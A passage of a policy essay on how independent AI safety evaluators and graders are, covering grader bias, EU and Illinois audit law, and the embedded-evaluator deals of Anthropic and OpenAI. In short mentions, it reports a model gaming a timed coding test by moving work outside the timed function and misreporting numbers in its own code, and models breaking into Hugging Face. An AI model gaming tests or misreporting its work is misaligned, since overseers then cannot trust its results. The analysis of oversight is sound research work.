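Graders' bias towards their own model family may be weak, however. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. They favoured stories from their own model family only slightly, but a grader's character did affect its scores. Stories are very different from safety transcripts, but if a grader's character also affects how it scores those, replacing the grader could make a new model look safer than the last one even if it isn't.

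A developer that changes graders should regrade its old transcripts so that the same grader scores both models. Suppose the old grader gave the old model 2.0 for misbehaviour, and the new grader gives the new model 1.7. If the new grader gives the old model's transcripts 1.6, the new model is slightly worse, despite the apparent improvement.

### Checking answers by fixed rules

The cleanest way to avoid a model grader's preferences is to grade without a model. A program can run code to see if it works, or compare a maths answer with the correct one, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues used rule-based checks like these to establish which answers were right.

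Fixed rules work best when the result is easy to define. No simple rule can decide whether an answer was misleading or whether an agent should have asked for permission. A model may also satisfy a rule without doing what the evaluator wanted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming test that timed a particular function. Claude Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside that function, where it was not timed.

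It also matters who wrote the rules. The text-matching rules in OpenAI's example gave the same result every time, but the model under review had chosen what to count. If the model under review must help write the rules or repair the test code, evaluators can rerun the test on an older model whose behaviour has not changed. If the older model scored 62 before the repair and 71 after it, evaluators should find out why before trusting the new model's score.

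### Using a grader from another developer

A company could use a rival's model to grade its transcripts. This should remove direct self-preference and reduce preference leakage, as long as neither model learned much from the other. But the rival's model might be a worse grader, and the company would have to send transcripts from an unreleased product to a competitor's system. An outside evaluator would find it easier to use a rival's model, if her agreement with the developer allowed it.

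Several graders can also vote. For open-ended questions, Roytburg and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and accepted an answer as better only if at least two of the three agreed. If each of three graders is wrong about 10 per cent of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

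In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models could all learn the same common misconception. Suppose all three graders are wrong about the same 6 per cent of answers, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. Each grader is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time. Adding more graders with the same misconception would not bring that below 6 per cent.

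Roytburg and colleagues found enough cases to analyse separately in which another model had given the same wrong answer as the grader. Some of those models came from the same family, so we can't infer from this how often rival developers' models share an error. An evaluator could measure that by giving graders from different developers transcripts with known faults and counting how many faults they all miss. Unanimous approval is much less reassuring if the graders usually miss the same faults.

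### Having people check a sample

People can catch mistakes that every model shares, but they cannot read every transcript. They can check a random sample that includes transcripts the grader passed. If they read only the ones it flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the faults it missed.

Suppose a grader reads 10,000 transcripts and correctly flags 200 for bad behaviour. People then read 500 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and find five that it should have flagged. That is 1 per cent, so the grader probably missed about 98 in all, which would make the true total about 300. Because this estimate is based on only five transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 30 to 230 missed transcripts. The sample could also easily miss a kind of failure that occurred only twice.

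Human readers can also be wrong, and a quick check can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. When peralice tested Fable 5.2, an automated grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed them and suspected a bug in the grader because the model's explanations were so plausible. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

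People who check a sample therefore need time to compare the model's account with what it actually did. They should also record their own verdict before they see the grader's, so that it doesn't influence them. If a careful reading takes 30 minutes, 500 transcripts would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic was releasing models every month or two in early 2026, so it would need several people to finish such a check before each release.

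## Laws that let assessors use what they assess: the EU AI Act and US state audit rules

Developers mostly decide for themselves how far a model may help with its own evaluation. For some AI systems, however, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an outside body to check the system before anyone can sell it. The Act allows that body to use the system it is checking, but the limits on that use are hard to determine.

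### When the Act requires an outside assessor

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has appointed to check products against EU law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain when a company needs one. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses the organisations that carry out such checks. They note that scholars have criticised the EU for leaving these assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

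Only "high-risk" AI systems need an assessment, and a notified body carries out only some of these.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Other listed uses, such as education and employment | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device | Usually a notified body, under the rules for that product |

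The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A program that ranks job applicants needs no notified body, and neither does a general assistant that people use to write code, which is not normally a high-risk system.

### A permission followed by a ban

Article 31 sets the requirements for notified bodies. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It also allows the use of assessed systems that are "necessary for the operations of the conformity assessment body", as well as use for personal purposes.

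Paragraph 5 seems to contradict this, because it bars the body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in the "use" of high-risk AI systems, as well as in their design, development or marketing.

Suppose a notified body assesses medical devices and lifts. One of its assessors wears an insulin pump with an AI system that sets the dose, and the lift in the body's office has an AI safety component. Paragraph 4 appears to let the assessor keep her pump and her colleagues ride the lift, though both count as "use".

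The paragraphs can be reconciled in at least three ways. In one reading, paragraph 5 might cover only people who use a system as a business, for example by running it for customers. That would match the other activities on the list, which are all commercial. Paragraph 5 also bars assessors from representing "the parties engaged in those activities", which makes more sense for companies than for lift passengers.

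The conflict would remain even if the permission to use a system covered only the body's other staff and the ban covered only its managers and assessors, because paragraph 5 names the body itself as well as its staff.

On the strictest interpretation, paragraph 4 means only that using a system does not make the body dependent on the provider, and paragraph 5 still forbids the use. The permission in paragraph 4 would then have almost no effect. I find the commercial interpretation the most convincing because it gives both paragraphs a practical effect.

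The Commission's summary of Article 31, which is not legally binding, does not mention assessors' use of the systems they assess. In practice, accreditation bodies may have to decide how much use is acceptable. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a notified body that meets the relevant standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Those who check it against that standard will therefore have some influence over the limit.

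### A clause written for ordinary products

The permission comes from the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a template for EU product laws. Its Article R17 is clearer than the AI Act because the permission comes right after the ban it limits.

| | 2008 template | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors must not be | Designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer of the products they assess | No such list |
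| Permission to use assessed products | If necessary for the body's operations, or for personal purposes | The same |
| Ban on direct involvement in use | Covers "those products" | Covers "high-risk AI systems" |
| Pay that depends on the results of assessments | Banned for top managers and assessors | Not mentioned in Article 31 |

The template first bars assessors from using the products they assess. On its own, this ban would stop a toy assessor from buying a toy for her own child, and the permission was clearly meant to prevent that kind of result. It must have been meant to cover assessors too, since they are among the people banned. This counts against the idea that only a body's other staff may use assessed systems.

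The AI Act dropped the ban on being a user but kept the exception to it. It also widened the wording of the later ban from the products in question to high-risk AI systems in general. Read literally, the new wording would, for no obvious benefit, bar a lift assessor from being directly involved in using a program that ranks job applicants, even if her employer never assesses such programs.

### A product that does the assessor's thinking

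The AI Act's clause letting assessors use the systems they assess was copied from product law. It suits a product such as a lift, because riding one every day doesn't make an assessor worse at inspecting lifts, and she doesn't use the lift to write her report. Few high-risk AI systems would help her write the report either. But legislators could copy the clause into a law on general-purpose models, where it would work much less well because the model being assessed could help write the report.

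One problem with the word "necessary" is that the clause would give the most freedom to the evaluators that rely most on the model. An organisation that has trained all its staff on the model and cancelled its other software can show that it needs the model much more easily than one that has kept alternatives and could switch within a day. American accounting regulators, by contrast, doubt that a purchase is ordinary if it is significant to the auditor.

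Under a stricter test, a model would be necessary only if no other model could do the work. Evaluators could then rarely use the model they were judging, because a competitor's model could usually do the same work. They would instead become customers of that competitor, and Article 31 also requires them to be independent of the provider's competitors. An ordinary subscription probably would not breach that requirement, but heavy reliance on the competitor might.

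The word "operations" is also too broad, since it could cover payroll as well as reading the provider's technical documents and drafting the verdict. The clause does not distinguish between using the assessed model for payroll, which creates some reliance on it, and using it to draft the verdict, which also creates a self-review threat.

Personal use can also be harmful. The assessor with the insulin pump may dread a finding that would take it off the market, or she may check it more carefully than anyone else because her life depends on it. An evaluator who talks to a chatbot at home every evening will bring the same habits and trust to evaluating it at work.

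Article 31 requires notified bodies to have staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, and a complete ban on use would remove one way to get it. The law would be more useful if it distinguished between use that teaches an assessor about a system and use that she depends on.

### General-purpose models and the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 31. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 31 is in a different part of the Act, so the delay does not apply to it.

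The amendments also kept a rule that applies the two paragraphs on independence, Article 31(4) and (5), to bodies approved under other product laws. A body approved to assess medical devices, for example, may also check whether the AI in them meets the Act's requirements, provided that an authority has assessed the body against those paragraphs and several other parts of Article 31. The amendments added that such a body must apply for approval under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

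Another change affects companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for that assessment, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

A notified body could therefore assess an emotion recognition system built on the same model that its staff use to write reports. Article 31's rules on use would not cover the staff's writing assistant, because it is a separate system and is not high-risk. The body would still have to protect its impartiality and avoid activities that might conflict with its independent judgement, but these general duties leave it to decide whether its staff rely on the model too much.

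### "Operational dependence" in the EU's code of practice

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately, and developers of the most advanced ones can meet their obligations by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that those obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code agree that independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. These evaluators must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk they are testing and proper information security. The developer must give them enough access, time and computing power, and the code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

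"Operational dependence" comes closer to covering heavy use of the model than anything in Article 31, but the code does not define the term. It cannot include needing the developer's permission to test the model, or no evaluator would qualify. It might mean only that an evaluator relies on the developer's offices, staff or computers. It could also mean that she cannot do her ordinary work without the developer's product.

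Anna, the hypothetical evaluator who pays the standard price for a model and uses it all day, would pass the narrower test. Whether she passed the broader one would depend on how much of her work would stop if the developer closed her account. METR would face a similar question about the free tokens it uses for everyday engineering.

The broader test could backfire, because the code lets a developer go without external evaluators if it searches properly and cannot find qualified ones. A public call open for 20 working days is the code's example of a search. Suppose that there are 12 qualified evaluators and ten of them could not work without the developer's model. Excluding those ten leaves two, and if both are busy, the developer may release the model with no external evaluation. It would have to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, but an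 evaluation by one of the other ten might have been more informative. (A developer can also skip the external evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe.)

The code bars the developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' permission. This protection does not clearly cover an evaluator's other work. An evaluator who asks the developer's model to tidy a draft of her findings sends them to the company she is judging, perhaps weeks before she meant to share them.

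### Who may carry out an audit in Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state has therefore had to decide whether using a model, or working for a firm that has contracts with its developer, would disqualify an auditor.

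Illinois does require an audit, under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement that it follow its own published safety framework. She doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe, but her opinion of it could still affect her work. She may be too ready to accept a risk assessment that looks thin if it agrees with her own good experience of the model.

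Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not define "independent". It bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", a phrase it also leaves undefined. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

An auditor's own use of the model would probably not count. Anna's subscription gives her no share in the developer's success. It does give the developer some of her money, and the rule applies in both directions, but counting every such payment would disqualify any firm that subscribed to the developer's chatbot. Unlike the US rules for financial auditors, the Act has no explicit exception for ordinary customers, so a court might have to infer one. Large amounts of free use would be harder to dismiss, because the auditor would receive something valuable from the developer besides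 her fee.

It is harder to say whether the firm's other contracts would disqualify it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the bill as allowing no financial interest between the auditor and the developer except payment for the audit. That would exclude the consultancy that employs Maria, the invented evaluator, because it sells systems built on the developer's model. But if "financial interest" means only something like shares or loans, her firm could do the audit.

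The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A court could therefore apply accountants' rules on business relationships, which would probably exclude Maria's firm. It is unclear whether suitable standards exist for AI. The industry group NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that AI auditing had no recognised standards, established methods or certified auditors. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 the next day (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that amendments had clarified auditors' qualifications, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic and others.

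If Maria's firm did qualify, the audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved and explain how the firm manages them. Auditors could also declare their own use of the model there, though the Act is unclear on whether they must. The developer then publishes the report and may remove details to protect trade secrets if it describes and justifies the cuts. The public might therefore learn that the firm had a contract with the developer but not how much it was worth.

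A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The fine alone may not deter a large developer from hiring an auditor it already does a lot of business with.

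## An evaluator that is also a major customer: Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has chosen an evaluator it already does a lot of business with. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a global consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and examine how it manages their risks. Accenture's programmers use Anthropic's coding tool, and its consultants help other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is in much the same position as Maria's invented consultancy, but on a far larger scale.

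### The agreement of September 2026

Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought earlier in the year, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Its evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and releasing it, and question staff directly.

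There are good reasons to want evaluators this close. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Gadinis makes a similar point about corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022. Insiders in those cases knew what was wrong well before outsiders did.

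Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), Anthropic's share would pay for at least 400 of them. Faculty employed about 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Some of the money will presumably go to computing power and training instead.

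Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but it will still be paying its own evaluator.

### A customer and a sales partner

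The commercial partnership is older than the evaluation agreement. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the plan to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers "our largest ever deployment". The two companies also formed a joint business group with its own teams and sales strategy. They began developing products for banks, hospitals and governments, and agreed to fund a centre inside Accenture to design more of them.

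| Accenture's tie to Anthropic | What a harsh finding could cost Accenture |
|---|---|
| Its developers work with Claude Code | Disruption, if they had to change tools |
| It is training about 30,000 staff on Claude | Part of the value of that training |
| It sells products and services built on Claude | Sales to worried clients |
| Anthropic pays it to evaluate Claude | Future evaluation work |

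As a customer, Accenture has a reason to want an accurate evaluation. If Claude Code wrote insecure programs, some of them would end up in Accenture's own systems, and clients would expect Accenture to repair any in theirs. Accenture is also harder to pressure than a small nonprofit, because Anthropic would not want to offend the company behind its largest deployment.

But these are mainly reasons to look for faults and tell Anthropic about them privately. A public warning could put off the clients Accenture sells Claude to. The commercial ties could therefore make Accenture more likely to find a fault but less likely to report it to anyone outside Anthropic. If Accenture only bought Claude, it would have much less reason to keep quiet. The joint products come closer to the mutual interest that compromised Ernst and Young's independence.

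Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude, but the two groups may still share a boss. When Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its global management committee, according to Accenture (2026). An evaluator who has no contact with the sales staff could still know that the head of her unit helps run a company that profits from Claude.

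To separate evaluation from Claude sales properly, Accenture would have to ensure that nobody responsible for those sales could set an evaluator's pay, assign her work or approve her findings. It could also give the evaluators another developer's model for drafting and analysis, so they relied less on Claude. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out many details of embedded evaluation, and at the end of October Gadinis still described the company as "working to develop an evaluator".

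### "Other significant commercial business"

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

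- **Independence:** developers do not own or govern the evaluators, who keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- **Different viewpoints:** each developer uses several evaluation organisations and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Transparency:** evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the developer's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only certain interests, such as security and privacy.
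- **Protection from retaliation:** an unflattering finding does not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
- **Access:** evaluators can see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments can see, and can talk to employees alone.

Under the first condition, an evaluation organisation should also not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The letter does not mention Accenture, but Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic clearly fits that description, so on any ordinary reading Accenture fails the condition.

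It is harder to say whether the purchase of Claude Code would fail it too. Buying is commercial business just as selling is, and the word "other" presumably excludes only the evaluation itself. But the letter does not define "significant". At a hypothetical price of $100 a month for each of 30,000 developers, Accenture would pay $36 million a year. That is more than many nonprofits spend but little for a company of Accenture's size, so the purchase might look insignificant when measured against revenue.

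The disruption from cancelling it would be a better measure of how significant the business is, as it was for Anna's subscription. If Accenture dropped Claude Code, tens of thousands of programmers would have to change how they work, so buying model access on this scale counts as significant business. It would be less significant if the developers already used a rival's tool regularly.

The condition works less well for free access. Free tokens are arguably not commercial business, but METR might have more trouble replacing them than a company would have replacing a subscription. An evaluator could therefore meet the condition and still depend on the developer more than a paying customer does.

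The people who wrote the condition also have a stake in it. The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a member of METR's policy staff. Both organisations later agreed to work inside OpenAI, so a rule that excludes large consultancies would remove some of their competitors. Accenture could also argue that any firm able to supply hundreds of evaluators quickly is bound to have other dealings with AI companies. These points suggest that a strict rule would leave fewer evaluators to choose from, but they don't justify Accenture's conflict of interest.

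### Objections to the Forum's own standard

The Forum's *AEF-1* standard turns general principles about independence into specific checks. One clause requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

Paying for an evaluation would not by itself violate the control clause, though a developer that provided most of an evaluator's income might come close to violating it. The evaluator would have to disclose any financial dependence, which could include large amounts of free or discounted access but not an ordinary subscription like Anna's.

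In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticizes *AEF-1* for ignoring most of the existing research on conflicts of interest despite running to about 19 pages, when medical journal editors manage with about one. His strongest objection is that *AEF-1*'s employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month can therefore answer no.

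This happened in METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. One of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR also disclosed the talks publicly, in a disclosure Bak-Coleman cites. Even so, an evaluator who expects an offer may not want to embarrass her future employer.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a stricter test: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". For the job talks, the answer should depend on what the evaluator did. Many outsiders would trust the assessment less if she had chosen the method behind METR's main estimate, but they probably wouldn't mind if she had only checked a colleague's arithmetic.

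Scientific journals usually ask about past competing interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. A similar question in *AEF-1* would have revealed that one contributor to a METR report on several developers had recently left OpenAI, a fact missing from the report's checklist. His former job would not have to disqualify him, because former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, and a complete ban would waste that knowledge.

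Bak-Coleman also finds that the control clause covers only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic could therefore assess OpenAI without breaking the clause, although it would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. Someone with ties to a rival manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

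His earlier article focused on donors and careers. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if charities linked to oil companies paid for an environmental inspector. The comparison is fair about appearances, but shared funders do not prove that anyone softened a finding. METR's latest assessment of Anthropic, for instance, criticised the company's redactions and made Anthropic's progress look faster than the company's own public report had.

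People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to *AEF-1*, which he criticized in the second. He also says he used AI extensively to draw the chart of these connections because he was busy applying for jobs. If even a critic of evaluators' ties to the industry uses AI to document them, a complete ban on its use would be hard to enforce.

### OpenAI's four assessors

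OpenAI chose smaller and more specialised evaluators than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The details in the table come from the organisations' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of its terms |
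|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
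| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

None of them appears to have a commercial partnership with OpenAI as large as Accenture's with Anthropic. Goodfire, however, may be partly owned by a competitor of the company it is assessing, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. An organisation that helps OpenAI's researchers debug a model would also face a self-review threat if it later had to judge whether that model was safe.

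The four have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access does not reach that level. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, along with selected tests and many past transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

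Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with concerns might therefore decide not to contact the team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

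On paper, Anthropic has offered broad access to an evaluator with a serious commercial conflict of interest, while OpenAI has given narrower access to organisations with fewer commercial ties. This comparison is slightly too favourable to Anthropic, because Anthropic's offer is a general promise and OpenAI's terms are detailed. Accenture's evaluators may find that access "comparable to an employee's" also comes with exceptions.

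### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication during negotiations. Its two sources said that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. The talks were moving quickly, so the report describes an early stage rather than the final terms.

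The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who sees how Anthropic trains a model could work at OpenAI the next year. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. If a new training method makes a model deceptive, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

The companies were also discussing two precautions that could weaken an evaluation. One was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, which might discourage staff from speaking frankly. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but deprive evaluators of a basis for comparison. If it applied to whole organisations, not just individuals, it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

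OpenAI's later agreements give evaluators editorial control, but with important exceptions. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", a phrase that could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the risks of those models were one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

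Apollo has somewhat better protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but cannot ask it to remove something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this if it can verify it independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and engineers' mistakes, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the most embarrassing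 evidence.

### The next invitation

An evaluator may depend on a developer for permission to carry out her next assessment. This pressure would remain even if every evaluator gave up AI tools, and Bak-Coleman argues that *AEF-1* cannot deal with it.

Daily use mostly affects what an evaluator notices, while the hope of future access is more likely to affect what she reports and perhaps which questions she asks. That hope can also influence someone with no personal ambition, because she may believe that four more years inside the company will do more good than one blunt paragraph in a report.

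An invented example shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose that an evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of another invitation after each ordinary report, and that the first refusal ends the relationship for good. She can expect nine more assessments on average:

0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

If she publishes one harsh report, her chance of the next invitation falls to 50 per cent, and then returns to 90 per cent if she gets it. Her expected number of future assessments is now:

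0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5

She therefore loses four assessments on average after a harsh report. If she has only one developer to work with, those four may be most of her career. If five developers regularly invite her, she can risk annoying one with a harsh report, unless the others take it as a warning.

Transluce will face this pressure soon. Its six-week pilot started in early December. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. Not taking a fee does little to reduce the pressure, because access is worth more to Transluce than a fee would be.

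Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make quiet retaliation harder. A longer contract would help more. If OpenAI committed to three assessments in advance, it could not cancel the second after disliking the first. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and the loss of funding, but a developer that does not renew an agreement can always give another reason.

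### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some good evidence for Anthropic's preference for pooled or public funding comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers do now. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

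The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff checked a random sample of the auditors' readings by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants emitted too much dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

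Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so most of the false readings seem to have come from the incentives rather than incompetence. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much central payment would have achieved without the random assignment or the repeat checks.

### What this design would change for Accenture

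A similar system for AI could collect money from every large developer and let an independent body choose the evaluators. Anthropic would no longer select or pay Accenture. If the body assigned evaluators at random, a harsh report would not reduce Accenture's chance of further work, so Accenture would not lose the four assessments in the earlier example. The developers would have to stay out of running the fund, because otherwise they could use it to put the same pressure on evaluators.

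Repeat checks would also help. Suppose Accenture's team records 100 findings and plays down five of them. If a second team examines 20 of the 100 at random, it has about a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, so Accenture would be taking a considerable risk for little gain.

But an AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke from a chimney, which should come out about the same for any competent technician. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. The second team could rerun tests and regrade transcripts, but it would need the same access as the first, and developers have been reluctant to grant that even once. If both teams relied on Claude to read the transcripts, they might also miss the same faults.

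The Gujarat design would not change the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. A central fund could pay for the evaluation, but Accenture would still sell products built on Claude and would lose sales if clients stopped trusting Claude. Its developers would still use Claude Code every day. An evaluator who had grown used to Claude's faults would keep overlooking them no matter who paid her, because she wouldn't know she was making a mistake.

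The independent body would therefore also need a rule on commercial ties, such as the one in the Forum's letter. It could assign Accenture to evaluate OpenAI instead of Anthropic, but a company that profits from selling Claude might be too willing to find serious faults in a rival's model. The body could exclude every firm that sells services built on these models, including Accenture, but it would then have to rely on a few small organisations that the developers already know well.
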